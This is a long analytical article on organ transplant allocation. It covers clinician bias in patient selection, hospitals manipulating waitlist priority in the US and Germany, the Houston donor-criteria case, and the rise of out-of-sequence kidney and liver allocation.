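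The researchers also asked 44 clinicians to think aloud as they decided, and here race seemed to matter more. The clinicians believed the Black man was sicker, and they worried more about whether they could trust him and he would follow treatment. They offered the white man a transplant and the Black man a pump.

Breathett and colleagues argue that the interviews are closer to practice because selection committees talk rather than fill in surveys. That's a fair point, but talking to a researcher also differs from taking part in a committee meeting. Interpreting 44 interviews also depends more on the analysts' judgement than comparing 422 sets of ratings does. The experiment is fairly strong evidence against a large racial bias in private ratings and weaker evidence for a bias in discussion.

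In a second experiment, which focused on women, Breathett, Yee and colleagues interviewed 46 US clinicians at a transplant conference (*Association of Gender and Race with Allocation of Advanced Heart Failure Therapies*, 2020). Twenty considered a white woman, twenty a Black woman, three a white man and three a Black man. The clinicians criticised the women's appearance more harshly than the men's and had more doubts about the women's support at home. They saw children as a liability for the women, especially the Black woman, and thought a husband was inadequate support.

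But the final recommendations did not differ detectably, and clinicians favoured a pump over a transplant for all four patients. According to slides published by the National Academies, the average transplant rating was 7.53 for the Black woman and 6.53 for the white woman (P = 0.56), so the difference, if real, would favour the Black woman. With only 20 clinicians per woman, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias in either direction. The comparison with men is even weaker, because only six clinicians considered a man and the researchers relied partly on their earlier study.

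Social support is a legitimate concern because a heart recipient needs help with a demanding course of treatment. But clinicians can't measure it with a blood test, and guessing whether a husband will help or children will get in the way leaves more room for stereotypes than reading a creatinine result.

In the 2019 interviews, clinicians typically formed an overall impression first, then considered urgency and earlier care, and assessed trust later. The first impression could have anchored their later judgments, but the researchers did not test this by varying the order of the information. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients' details between repetitions, so some of the reversals they counted may reflect anchoring on whichever detail came first rather than random changes of mind.

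The race of the person choosing could matter as well as the race of the patient. Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022), in *Race and resource allocation*, asked 2,580 US and UK adults to allocate ventilators or vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants' race made no difference in the United States but affected ventilator decisions in the United Kingdom. The participants were members of the public, so we can't infer from the survey how intensive-care doctors would choose.

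### What patient records can show

Patient records cover far more people than any vignette experiment, and they do show gaps by race and sex. In *Racial and Sex Inequities*, Cascino, Somanchi and colleagues (2022) studied 12,310 people with heart failure on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Black patients were 3.0% less likely than white patients to receive a heart pump, and women were 7.9% less likely than men.

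Stereotyping is only one possible cause of disparities in treatment. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Outcomes and Treatment of Patients Admitted*, an analysis of US hospital admissions for heart failure, found that Black and Hispanic patients received fewer transplants and pumps. But white patients more often had cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, so differences in severity could explain part of the gap.

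Women account for 54% of deaths from heart failure but only 25% of candidates on the heart transplant list, according to *Cardiomyopathies in Women*. Much of this gap seems to arise before a transplant committee meets. It exists partly because women more often have a type of heart failure that surgeons less often treat with a transplant or pump. The review also cites a study in which women made up 27% of the patients whom doctors referred for evaluation. If that figure is typical, the list would still be nearly three quarters men even if committees treated every referred patient identically.

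Racial gaps in outcomes can also come from where patients are treated. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Peri-and Post-operative Cardiac Surgery* (Scott, Gouchoe and colleagues, 2024), a review, describes a study of deaths after bypass operations. Differences in hospital quality explained 35% of the gap between white and non-white patients, and hospital quality and socioeconomic status together explained 53%. The study concerned survival after surgery, not selection, but it illustrates how much of a racial gap can come from something other than the decision about an individual patient. The unexplained remainder isn't a measure of prejudice, since it includes everything the researchers couldn't record.

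### Pressure in committees

A group can correct one member's mistake only if the other members say what they think. If a senior surgeon speaks first and the rest go along, the committee's decision would reflect only that surgeon's opinion, including any bias in it. When 80% of reviewers would support a patient, two five-member panels that decide by majority disagree 11% of the time if their members vote independently. If everyone follows the first speaker, the panels disagree 32% of the time, as often as two reviewers deciding alone.

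Breathett, Yee and colleagues (2023) recorded about a month of selection meetings at four US heart centres for *Group Dynamics and Allocation of Advanced Heart Failure Therapies*. They scored how well each group worked, including whether members challenged groupthink, shared critical opinions and admitted mistakes. The meetings covered 87 patients, and the committees selected 57% of the women and 38% of the men for a transplant or pump. Better scores were associated with a higher chance of selection for women and a lower chance for men (P = 0.035 for the difference between the sexes).

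This could mean that open discussion counteracts stereotypes about women. But only about 21 of the 87 patients (24%) were women, and they were already more likely than men to be selected, so a further shift towards women isn't obviously a correction. The cause could also run the other way, because difficult cases may provoke better debate than straightforward ones. The results justify running an experiment, but they aren't evidence that group pressure harms women.

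Mayo Clinic's *Objectivity In Allocation Of Advanced Heart Failure (SOCIALHF) Therapies Trial* describes a trial that randomises whole groups of clinicians. The Hospitalist reported that 14 US sites would either continue as usual or receive training to reduce bias, along with objective measures of social support and help with group discussion. The trial was due to finish in September 2026. It counts how many women and minority patients receive treatment, so it can show whether the training changes who is selected. It would also need to compare how patients fare to show that the choices are better.

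### The patient in front of the doctor

People often do more for someone they can identify than for people they know only as a statistic. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Reviewers of exception requests are prone to this effect because the file describes one patient's history and symptoms but not the people who will drop a place if they approve the request.

The effect could help explain why heart boards approve almost every exception, but hospitals may just submit mostly strong cases. The kidney experiments can't settle this, because participants saw both patients side by side in equal detail. A direct test would show some reviewers only the request, and others the same request with a description of the next patient on the list. If the second group approved fewer requests, the added description would explain the difference.

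The decision to accept an organ also centres on one known patient. In *It's not necessarily science based*, Jenkins, Hardman and colleagues (2026) interviewed clinicians about such decisions in UK heart and lung transplantation. They note that little research has examined these decisions.

Some doctors would reply that favouring their own patient isn't a bias. Under medical ethics, a doctor owes loyalty to the patient they are treating, who has nobody else to make the case. A doctor who held back a strong request out of concern for strangers on the list might be failing in that duty, just as a defence lawyer would be if they argued for the prosecution.

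The duty of loyalty is a good defence of a doctor who makes a truthful request. It doesn't extend to the reviewer, who owes the same consideration to the candidates who would move down. It also doesn't make the result fair, since a patient whose doctor applies persistently gains over one whose doctor rarely applies. If anything, the duty is a reason for someone else to make the final decision. Loyalty can't explain the differences in the heart interviews, because the patients were fictional.

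### Clinicians compared with MELD

Loyalty to a single patient is also a less likely explanation when one team ranks its whole waiting list. In *Liver transplant recipient selection*, Fink, Angus and colleagues (2005) examined such decisions made at a liver transplant unit in Victoria, Australia, between August 2002 and July 2004. The unit's clinicians ranked patients by judgement, and the researchers later worked out how MELD would have ranked them.

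The two methods agreed on 758 of 1,118 decisions about priority, or 68%. Only 23 of the 52 patients who received a liver would have received it under MELD. The clinicians didn't always follow their own ranking either, since only 29 of the 52 had been a priority on the unit's list in the week before the transplant. They may have had good reasons for some of these departures, such as the size of the donor liver or a sudden change in a patient's condition.

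Ten patients died waiting. Clinicians had prioritised them 9% of the time, whereas MELD would have done so 29% of the time. Six of the ten could have received a donor liver that went to someone else, and three of those six would have received it under MELD. Fink and colleagues conclude that using MELD might reduce deaths on the waiting list.

However, the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. When they correctly identified a patient in danger, that patient often received a liver and so could not die waiting. The deaths therefore come mostly from patients they did not prioritise, whereas MELD's rankings could not remove its top patients from the count in the same way. If the unit had given livers to the three patients whom MELD would have saved, three others would have gone without, and there is no way to tell from the records how many of them would have died.

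## How do doctors and hospitals manipulate a patient's place on the list?

A hospital can change a patient's chances of a transplant by giving more intensive treatment than the patient needs, by reporting false data, or by altering the settings that determine which organs the patient can receive. US hospitals shifted sharply towards treating heart patients with the devices that give them higher priority, though some of that shift was probably legitimate. Investigators in Germany found clear cases of false reporting. The best-known case of altered settings, in Houston, is still before a court.

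### Treatment that earns a higher status

A heart patient's status depends mainly on the treatment they receive, so a doctor can raise that status by choosing a different device. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, a 2018 ethics white paper, counts such treatment as manipulation only if the patient does not medically require it and doctors start, continue or step it up solely to raise the patient's priority.

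The current heart tiers date from October 2018, when six statuses replaced three. The new rules put patients on a balloon pump in status 2 and most patients with a durable implanted pump in status 4, which gave the implanted-pump patients lower priority than before. This gave hospitals choosing between the two devices a new reason to prefer the balloon pump.

The share of patients kept alive on a balloon pump until a heart arrived then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) cite these figures from a 2020 study by Huckaby and colleagues and call this type of manipulation "rampant". They add that doctors have since moved towards a more advanced temporary pump, but that the incentive is the same.

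Something similar happened under the old tiers, when a patient could reach top priority with two heart-stimulating drugs and a pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that measures pressures in and near the heart. Use of the catheter rose quickly once it counted towards priority, according to OPTN, although its complications normally rule out routine use. Some patients' blood vessels were then too damaged for another catheter, and hospitals cited that damage when they asked for top priority as an exception.

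### How much of the rise was legitimate?

Nobody seems to have measured this, and the increase from 7.0% to 24.9% can't answer the question, because at least three legitimate explanations could account for part of the increase.

First, the rule change could have raised the figure even if doctors had not changed how they treated patients. Suppose 100 patients are waiting, 10 of them on balloon pumps, and 40 hearts become available. If the device doesn't affect priority, about 4 of the 40 recipients will have a balloon pump, or 10%. If balloon pump patients go first, all 10 get hearts and make up 25% of recipients. The published percentages would include this effect if they count only patients who received a transplant, as the word "bridged" suggests. Counting balloon pumps among newly listed patients would avoid most of the problem.

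Second, the best treatment can depend on the expected wait. A durable pump involves major surgery, which makes more sense for someone who will wait a year than for someone who will wait two weeks. Once patients with a balloon could expect a heart sooner, the balloon became a more reasonable way to keep them alive until the transplant. A doctor who chooses it for this reason is still responding to the rule, but the patient may be better off.

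Third, doctors can reasonably disagree about who needs a balloon pump. *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy* (Khazanie and Drazner, 2019) describes a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 90 and a heart that pumps too little blood. Some physicians would consider a balloon pump, which earns status 2, and others drugs, which earn status 3. If a doctor thinks the two are about equally good and picks the pump because it gives the patient higher priority, the pump was not exactly unnecessary, and priority was not its sole purpose. The choice therefore falls outside OPTN's definition, even though it moved the patient up without any change in health.

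Because of these explanations, the 17.9-point rise can't be treated as a count of patients whose place on the list was manipulated. But they don't make manipulation unlikely, because hospitals also responded to incentives in cases where the patients' condition is a less plausible explanation for what the hospitals did.

OPTN cites a study by Snyder (2010) of liver patients before the 2002 reform, when being in intensive care still raised their priority. Intensive care was more common in areas with more competing transplant centres, and the patients' illness did not justify the difference. Scanlon and colleagues (2004) likewise found that heart centres in competitive areas in the 1990s were the most likely to list patients at the highest status.

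Competition between hospitals has no obvious effect on how sick a patient is, so these comparisons are better evidence of manipulation than a rise over time. Cities with several transplant centres may attract sicker patients, but the liver comparison accounted for how sick patients were. Neither study reports the share of patients affected, and according to the white paper, no study had assessed how common manipulation was.

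### False data

Falsification is easier to condemn, because no medical judgement can justify reporting a treatment that never took place. OPTN's ethical analysis excludes falsification because it plainly breaks the law or the network's policies.

According to the white paper, federal and state authorities alleged that three Chicago hospitals in the mid to late 1990s falsely reported liver patients as critically ill and kept them in intensive care to move them to the top of the list. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties.

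A hospital can also manipulate the list using a patient who really is sick. In what OPTN calls a "bait and switch", it lists very ill patients whom it may not intend to transplant. When one of them is offered a liver, the hospital holds the organ until it has been outside the body too long to go elsewhere, then gives it to a less sick patient of its own.

The German scandal became public in July 2012 and began with a transplant surgeon at the university hospital in Göttingen. The hospital had told Eurotransplant, the organisation that allocates organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries, that some liver patients were on dialysis when they were not. Germany also ranked liver patients by MELD, so the false reports raised their scores. The hospital had also listed patients with alcohol-related liver disease who had not abstained for the six months the guidelines required.

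Auditors then examined every liver programme in the country. In 2013 they reported serious violations at four: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Rechts der Isar hospital in Munich.

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter, arguing that each false report moved other patients down the list and that they might die as a result. They also brought charges over the deaths of three patients who had received transplants. OPTN writes that the German affair led to "multiple convictions", but in this central case the regional court acquitted the surgeon in May 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the verdict in June 2017.

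The courts did not find the reports true, but false reporting was not yet a crime in itself, and the evidence did not establish that the surgeon had accepted the death of a patient lower on the list. Homicide law is poorly suited to this kind of harm because, although someone probably loses a chance at an organ, it is rarely possible to identify that person or show that they would have lived.

Parliament closed the gap in 2013 by making it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to deliberately report false patient data. New rules require a panel from several departments to make listing decisions, so that one surgeon can't do it alone. Inspectors now visit every programme regularly.

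The scandal may also have led to deaths by discouraging donors. OPTN reports that donation rates fell by 20–40%. The German Organ Procurement Foundation counted 1,200 deceased donors in 2011 and 876 in 2013, a drop of 27%. Some of that drop might have happened without the scandal, but the decline the year before, from 1,296 donors in 2010, was only 7%, which is too small to explain all of it. Each donor can provide several organs, so the loss of 324 donors a year probably did more harm than the false reports.

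### Altering which offers a patient can receive

For each patient, hospitals set limits in the matching software on which donors they would accept, such as limits on the donor's age and weight. The software leaves the patient out of the match for any donor outside those limits. If the limits are narrow enough, the patient is still officially on the list but cannot get an offer.

The Houston case concerns limits of this kind at Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center. It is manipulation only in a broad sense, because the changes reduced patients' chances instead of raising them. The hospital and its regulators made findings separate from the criminal charges, which no court had decided by August 2026.

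The transplant network told Memorial Hermann about inappropriate changes to patient records in March 2024. Federal inspectors visited on 4 April and found improper changes in 12 of the 14 liver patients' records they reviewed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New details emerge in Memorial Hermann transplant probe*. The surgeon had typically made the changes around the time a patient became ill, and the hospital did not tell the patients.

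In one case, a patient was in hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The surgeon changed the patient's donor settings to allow a liver only from a donor who was under 6 years old and weighed between 70 and 200 pounds. A typical five-year-old weighs about 40 pounds, so almost no donor would qualify. Someone restored less restrictive settings months later.

The hospital stopped its liver and kidney transplants that April. It said in a statement that a doctor had made "inappropriate changes" to the database but did not name him (Stengle and Johnson, 2024, *Houston hospital says doctor's changes to a database made patients ineligible*). UTHealth Houston identified him as Steve Bynon in a statement defending him as a talented and caring physician.

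In February 2025 OPTN declared the hospital a Member Not in Good Standing, the most severe action it can take. Community Impact's *Memorial Hermann organ transplant department receives not in good standing notice* (2025) reports that OPTN's review found altered donor criteria had "effectively" inactivated patients, and that staff faced intimidation and retaliation for reporting problems. The hospital could keep operating but had to tell its transplant patients about the designation. It has since restricted access to the database and requires two people to validate each entry.

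A grand jury indicted Bynon on 14 January 2026 on five counts of making false statements in health care matters, each carrying a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, Bynon left patients functionally ineligible for a liver without their families or the rest of their medical team knowing. The indictment also alleges that Medicare paid for their care as if they could still receive offers.

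The charges concern five patients between March 2023 and March 2024. CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants* summarises the indictment's account of each case. One patient was ineligible for about 149 days and died in February 2024. Another was ineligible for about 69 days and died during transplant surgery. A third, who urgently needed a transplant, died two days after the alleged change. The other two received transplants at other hospitals. The indictment does not give a motive.

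Bynon pleaded not guilty. In a motion to dismiss the case, he acknowledged changing the criteria for the five patients but said they were too ill for a transplant (ABC13, *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records*, 2026). He also said that he kept them on the active list until their health improved, and that this was consistent with UNOS guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic. His next court date was 20 August 2026 (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*, 2026). Three civil suits were also pending in May.

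Even if the defence is right that the patients were too ill, stopping their offers without telling them would still be a problem. Hospitals often suspend patients who become too sick for surgery, but they have to review the decision formally and record the patient as inactive. A patient who knows about a suspension can ask when it will end or try another hospital. The two patients who received transplants elsewhere may have been healthier to begin with, so their outcomes don't prove that the other three would have lived. But none of the five could properly consider going elsewhere without knowing that offers had stopped.

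### Why a hospital would do it

A hospital has a reason to manipulate a patient's priority when

B + H > M + qL

B is the expected benefit to the patient of moving up, and H is the benefit to the hospital. M is the expected medical harm, q is the chance that someone detects and punishes the manipulation, and L is the size of the penalty. Nobody can measure all of these on one scale, but the inequality helps explain which kinds of manipulation to expect.

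The benefit to the patient can be very large, because a higher status may save their life. The hospital's benefits include revenue and reputation. OPTN adds that doing more transplants helps a hospital because regulators judge its bad outcomes against its total number of transplants. Khazanie and Drazner point out that this matters most to small programmes, which can lose an insurance contract after one or two unexpected deaths.

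The medical risk of unnecessary treatment, M, is not trivial. A balloon pump can reduce the blood supply to the abdominal organs, and bleeding becomes more likely the longer it stays in. Drugs given continuously to stimulate the heart can cause dangerous rhythms. But the expected penalty, qL, is close to zero when a doctor uses a real device on a patient who might plausibly need it, because an outsider can't easily show that the device was unnecessary. The expected penalty is much larger for falsely reporting dialysis, because no treatment records support the claim. So unnecessary treatment is probably more common than false data, even though false data poses no direct medical risk to the patient it favours.

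The hospital decides on the treatment, while the patient bears most of the harm. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) says that respect for the patient's autonomy would require doctors who escalate care to explain the harms, including those to other people, and to obtain informed consent. A hospital that skips this step could expose patients to risks they would have refused.

Manipulation doesn't increase the supply of organs. Suppose two equally sick patients at different hospitals need the same heart and will die without it. If both receive drugs, each has a 50% chance of getting it. A balloon pump puts a patient ahead of one on drugs, but causes complications that kill 4% of those who would otherwise survive the transplant. The table gives each patient's chance of survival.

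| | Patient B gets drugs | Patient B gets a balloon pump |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient A gets drugs** | A 50%, B 50% | A 0%, B 96% |
| **Patient A gets a balloon pump** | A 96%, B 0% | A 48%, B 48% |

A's doctor can improve A's chances by using the pump, whatever B's doctor does, and the same is true for B's doctor. But if both use it, each patient has a 48% chance, compared with 50% if neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The behaviour can therefore spread even among doctors who dislike it. Khazanie and Drazner write that physicians who interpret the rules too strictly risk putting their own patients at a disadvantage.

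Manipulation can't help overall in this example because the patients are equally sick. If doctors escalated care only for patients who were sicker than their status implied, the hearts might go to people who needed them more. If they escalated care for healthier patients, the loss would be greater than in the table. Whether manipulation has a net benefit therefore depends on whether doctors choose patients according to need, and the evidence about competition between hospitals suggests that their choices are partly based on something else.

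### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. They assume that people know roughly how a prediction formula works and will change their data if they gain more than they lose by doing so. Anagnostides and colleagues give the standard example of a loan applicant who misreports some details to look like a safer borrower. Ordinary prediction formulas, by contrast, are designed on the assumption that people's data stay the same whether or not anyone uses the formula to make decisions.

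In the simplest model of manipulation, a person can present a value different from their true one, but larger differences are harder to present. If a classifier gives high priority to everyone at or above a threshold, people just below it will present a higher value to reach it, while people far below won't, because it is too hard.

Suppose true urgency runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold for high priority is 60. High priority is worth 10 units, and each point of exaggeration subtracts 1 unit. Anyone whose true urgency is between 50 and 60 gains by presenting as a 60, so the top tier fills up with people who belong in the tier below.

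The designer could respond by raising the threshold to 70. Then only people with a true urgency above 60 would find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so almost exactly the right people would get priority. But those between 60 and 70 would have to exaggerate to get the priority they were already entitled to. In heart allocation, that could mean undergoing a riskier treatment. A patient at 65 whose doctor refuses to exaggerate would lose priority.

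A top tier that fills up also becomes less informative. The old status 1A was meant for patients who would probably die within a week, yet some waited in it for 6–12 months, according to OPTN. Among the highest-urgency heart candidates from 2010 to 2024, Anagnostides and colleagues found that 13.7% of deaths occurred within seven days of listing, while a quarter of those who died had survived for more than 118 days. This spread isn't all due to manipulation, since the data combine the old and new top tiers and a stable patient may have become sick later, but a single tier clearly grouped very different patients together.

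Replacing tiers with a continuous score would remove the sharp jump in priority from crossing a boundary, but hospitals could still gain by changing whatever the score measures. If patients gain priority by waiting, for example, hospitals have a reason to list them before they need a transplant, and a patient who deteriorates suddenly has had no time to gain that priority. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on inputs that hospitals can change and deterring manipulation, for instance through random audits.

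Training a new formula on past records doesn't solve the problem by itself. A model trained on years when only the sickest patients had balloon pumps will treat a pump as a sign of severe illness. If hospitals respond by using more pumps, that sign will become less reliable. The designers can retrain the model on the new data, but hospitals can then respond to the new version.

### The doctor's defence

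Khazanie and Drazner object to the word "gaming", which they say suggests something nefarious. A transplant doctor may be watching a patient deteriorate and know that a device would raise the patient's priority enough to get a heart in time. The tiers are crude, so on this view a doctor who escalates treatment is both being loyal to the patient and correcting a rule that doesn't reflect how sick the patient is.

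Khazanie and Drazner do not fully endorse this defence. They think that "patient advocacy" is just as inadequate a description, because doctors also have duties to their programmes and to society. (Drazner sat on the UNOS committee for heart and lung transplantation from 2014 to 2017, while the new heart rules were in preparation.)

OPTN accepts that doctors who escalate care usually mean to help their patient, and that they may succeed. But it concludes that escalating care solely to raise a patient's priority is unethical, because it delays a transplant for someone who is as sick or sicker and whom the doctor will never meet. OPTN also accepts that doctors can't be expected to balance their own patient's interests against everyone else's, and it sees this as a reason for common rules and safeguards.

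This argument is convincing when the patient doesn't need the treatment, but less so when the rule understates the patient's urgency, because the person who loses the heart might be less urgent. OPTN's definition largely excludes this case because it covers only care that isn't medically required.

In such cases, it is better for the doctor to request an exception, which requires stating the reason and spares the patient an unnecessary device. Heart boards approve nearly all requests, so a doctor with a sincere case has little need to disguise it as treatment. But that leniency also makes the exception process a weak check on doctors whose cases are not sincere.

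Escalating a patient's treatment also makes up for the rule's flaws for that patient only, and the rule may serve status 3 patients at other hospitals just as badly.

To prevent this, OPTN prefers to base allocation on objective criteria as far as possible. That should reduce the incentive for unnecessary treatment, since a blood test is harder to influence than the choice of a pump. But the German hospitals falsified data for a score based on blood tests, and in Houston the changes to donor settings kept patients from getting offers regardless of their scores.

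## Why are patients at the top of the list skipped, and does skipping save organs?

By 2024, procurement organisations were skipping patients at the top of the match run for nearly one transplant in five. They say this saves organs that would otherwise be wasted, and the kidneys involved are harder to place than average. But they often start skipping after offering the organ to only a few dozen patients, and researchers have not found that the practice reduces waste overall. The rate of skipping fell by about half after federal regulators intervened in 2025, and early figures show no increase in wasted kidneys.

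### From refusals to an open offer

An organ starts to deteriorate when surgeons cut off its blood supply. A kidney on a pump can last up to 48 hours, and the average kidney transplant happens after 20, according to *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Procurement organisations usually find recipients for hearts, lungs and livers before surgeons remove the organs. Kidneys are usually removed and tested first, so every refusal uses up some of the time left.

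Refusals are common even for usable kidneys. A quarter of transplanted kidneys are offered to at least 73 candidates before transplant, according to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*.

If the procurement organisation decides that working down the list will take too long, it usually makes an open offer, in which its staff choose a hospital and let that hospital give the organ to any of its patients. Neither the staff nor the hospital has to follow the ranking.

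### How often it happens

HRSA's *Staying Compliant* defines allocation out of sequence as offering, accepting or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from both the match run and the network's policy. HRSA measures this by counting five "bypass codes" that procurement organisations enter when they skip a patient. The codes cover operational reasons, an urgent change in the donor's condition, two versions of "expedited placement", and "other".

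The codes don't quite match the definition. The network told HRSA that the codes capture some cases that are consistent with policy, but HRSA (2025) accepted the measure anyway. The codes can also miss cases, and Tucker and colleagues conclude in *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* that irregular coding has hidden part of the practice.

Out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 340 in 2020 (2.3% of the total) to 2,931 in 2023 (15.8%), according to *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* (Mohan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, also searched the free-text explanations for phrases such as "open offer" and found 3,489 in 2023, which would be about 19%, and 4,595 in 2024 (22.6%). Across all organs, the 2024 figure was 19%,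 according to GAO's *Systemic Issues Plague Life-Saving Organ Transplant Program* (2026).

Out-of-sequence liver allocation also rose, from 5% to 18% between 2019 and 2024 (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*).

Procurement organisations differ widely in how often they skip patients. For livers, their rates ranged from 3.5% to 40.2% between 2022 and 2024, and 15 of the 57 organisations accounted for half of all cases, according to ConsultantLive's *Allocation Out of Sequence in Liver Transplantation Introduces Systematic Disparities in Access*. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of 0% to 43% for kidneys. Some of this variation must reflect local conditions, since an organisation surrounded by cautious hospitals will get more refusals. But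 the organisations also set their own criteria for skipping, so a patient's chance of being skipped depends partly on where the donor died.

### Who gained and who lost

Most donors give two kidneys, so researchers can compare patients who received kidneys from the same donor. Yu and colleagues found 4,313 donors with one kidney that went to a patient in order and another that went out of sequence. The two groups of recipients differed.

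| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis (everyone else) | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

These gaps may have arisen without anyone choosing patients by race or insurance, though the patients who were skipped are worse off either way. The kidney ranking favours patients who have waited longer, so any departure from it, even a random one, would tend to move kidneys towards people who have waited less. If those people are more often white, educated and privately insured, gaps in race, education and insurance would follow.

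In the liver data that ConsultantLive describes, 11 hospitals received more than half of the organs that bypassed other hospitals. Seven of those 11 were also among the most bypassed, probably because they are large and have patients near the top of many lists.

### What the New York Times found

The Times analysed more than 500,000 transplants and interviewed people who make the offers. It described the case of Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan who was first in line for an exceptionally good kidney in 2024. The kidney had gone to a hospital in Illinois for a multi-organ operation that fell through. Marcus's surgeon had already asked for the kidney and offered to collect it. It had been outside the donor's body for only 10 hours. The procurement organisation, LifeGift, instead made an open offer to the Illinois hospital, which gave the kidney to a man 3,557 places further down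 the list who had been waiting less than six months. LifeGift's chief executive said it had acted in good faith to place the kidney.

Some organisations had fixed time limits. Mid-America Transplant in St Louis required open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, and later cut the limit to eight hours and then six. Its head defended the policy by pointing to rule changes that widened the area for offers and left less time.

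Others seem to have skipped patients for convenience. Former employees of an organisation in South Carolina said that when they were too busy, their managers told them to give open offers to doctors listed on a spreadsheet. The organisation's chief executive said it used the spreadsheet only for organs at risk. Organisations also have a financial incentive to place organs quickly, because hospitals pay them a set fee per organ and a faster placement reduces staff costs.

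In Ohio, ten current or former employees of Lifebanc said that it steered organs to the Cleveland Clinic, where some of its leaders used to work and which it paid for medical advice. Lifebanc replied that it favours hospitals that are likely to say yes. But another hospital nearby accepted organs at a higher rate. (Lifebanc said that it made open offers there too.)

At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer came in. One of them, UVA Health, said its list contained patients who had agreed to accept lower-quality organs, which is a sensible reason to have one. But hospitals also have a reason to prefer healthier patients, because regulators and insurers monitor one-year survival. About 80% of donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but the share was less than 40% for hearts allocated out of sequence.

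The Times also found that, over five years, more than 1,200 people died after being skipped near the top of a list. That figure doesn't measure deaths caused by skipping, because some of the patients' doctors would have refused the organ, and in each case someone else received it.

The organisations dispute many of the allegations made in the interviews, but the figures on organ quality are harder to dismiss. In 2024, 37% of the kidneys allocated out of sequence had above-average quality scores, so the practice was not confined to poor organs that nobody wanted.

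### The procurement organisations' defence

The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO) calls skipping patients "rescue pathway allocation" and blames conflicting federal rules. Procurement organisations have to pursue every organ they can, including those from older and sicker donors, while hospitals have reasons to refuse such organs. AOPO (2025) says that hospitals refused the 8,570 kidneys that went unused in 2023 more than 26 million times, or about 3,000 times per kidney.

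These organisations are under pressure. A federal grading system could close some of them for recovering or placing too few organs, and several were suing to prevent this in October 2026, according to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026). Since 2021, they have also had to offer kidneys to all hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor before offering them to more distant ones, which increased the number of offers.

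AOPO adds that hospitals had refused each "rescued" kidney more than 200 times on average. This sounds incompatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that in 2024 the typical organisation began skipping at position 29 on the list, down from position 466 in 2020. But AOPO's figure is a mean and theirs is a median. If nine kidneys collect 30 refusals each and a tenth collects 2,000, the mean is 227. The mean describes the hardest cases well and the usual case badly. (AOPO may also be counting refusals that came after the first skip.)

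Starting to skip patients early isn't necessarily wrong, though. If the first ten hospitals all find the same fault in a kidney, waiting for another hundred to refuse it only makes the kidney worse. *Fixing a Mismatch*, an article on matching donors and recipients by age, similarly argues that most surgeons would rather transplant an older kidney locally and quickly than wait for hours while distant hospitals turn it down. It proposes giving older local patients priority for such kidneys, so that the patients who could receive them quickly would also be next on the list.

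Another defence of skipping is that it takes little autonomy from patients, because doctors already decide on most offers without asking them. Ladin and Kulkarni, in *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making*, attribute this view to the ethicist Courtwright and answer that patients who never learn about a skipped offer can't change their preferences or question their doctors. That is true, but patients often don't hear about ordinary refusals either. The stronger objection is that when a patient is skipped, nobody who represents them has a chance to accept the organ.

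### Does skipping prevent waste?

Suppose that 60 of every 100 kidneys of some kind would be transplanted through the list, and 90 through open offers. Skipping patients for all 100 would save 30 kidneys, but it would also redirect 60 that higher-ranked patients would have received. To judge the practice, we need to know how many kidneys would have been transplanted through the list, and we can't learn that from the fact that a kidney was transplanted after patients were skipped.

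HRSA argues that skipping doesn't save organs, because organ waste rose as skipping did and organisations that skip more also waste more. Mohan and colleagues likewise found that skipping had no appreciable effect on organ use between 2020 and 2023. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because organisations were recovering more organs from older and sicker donors over the same period, which would increase both waste and attempts to avoid it. Similarly, an organisation with many such donors might skip often and waste many organs, but still waste fewer than if it had followed the list.

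Henson and colleagues compared how organisations allocated livers, using measures that adjust for such differences. Skipping was not correlated with donor yield, which measures how successfully an organisation turns donors into transplants. If skipping rescued many livers, the organisations that skipped most should have had better yields. Hospitals that took more out-of-sequence livers did accept more offers in general, but organisations seek out willing hospitals, so we'd expect this whether or not the livers needed rescuing.

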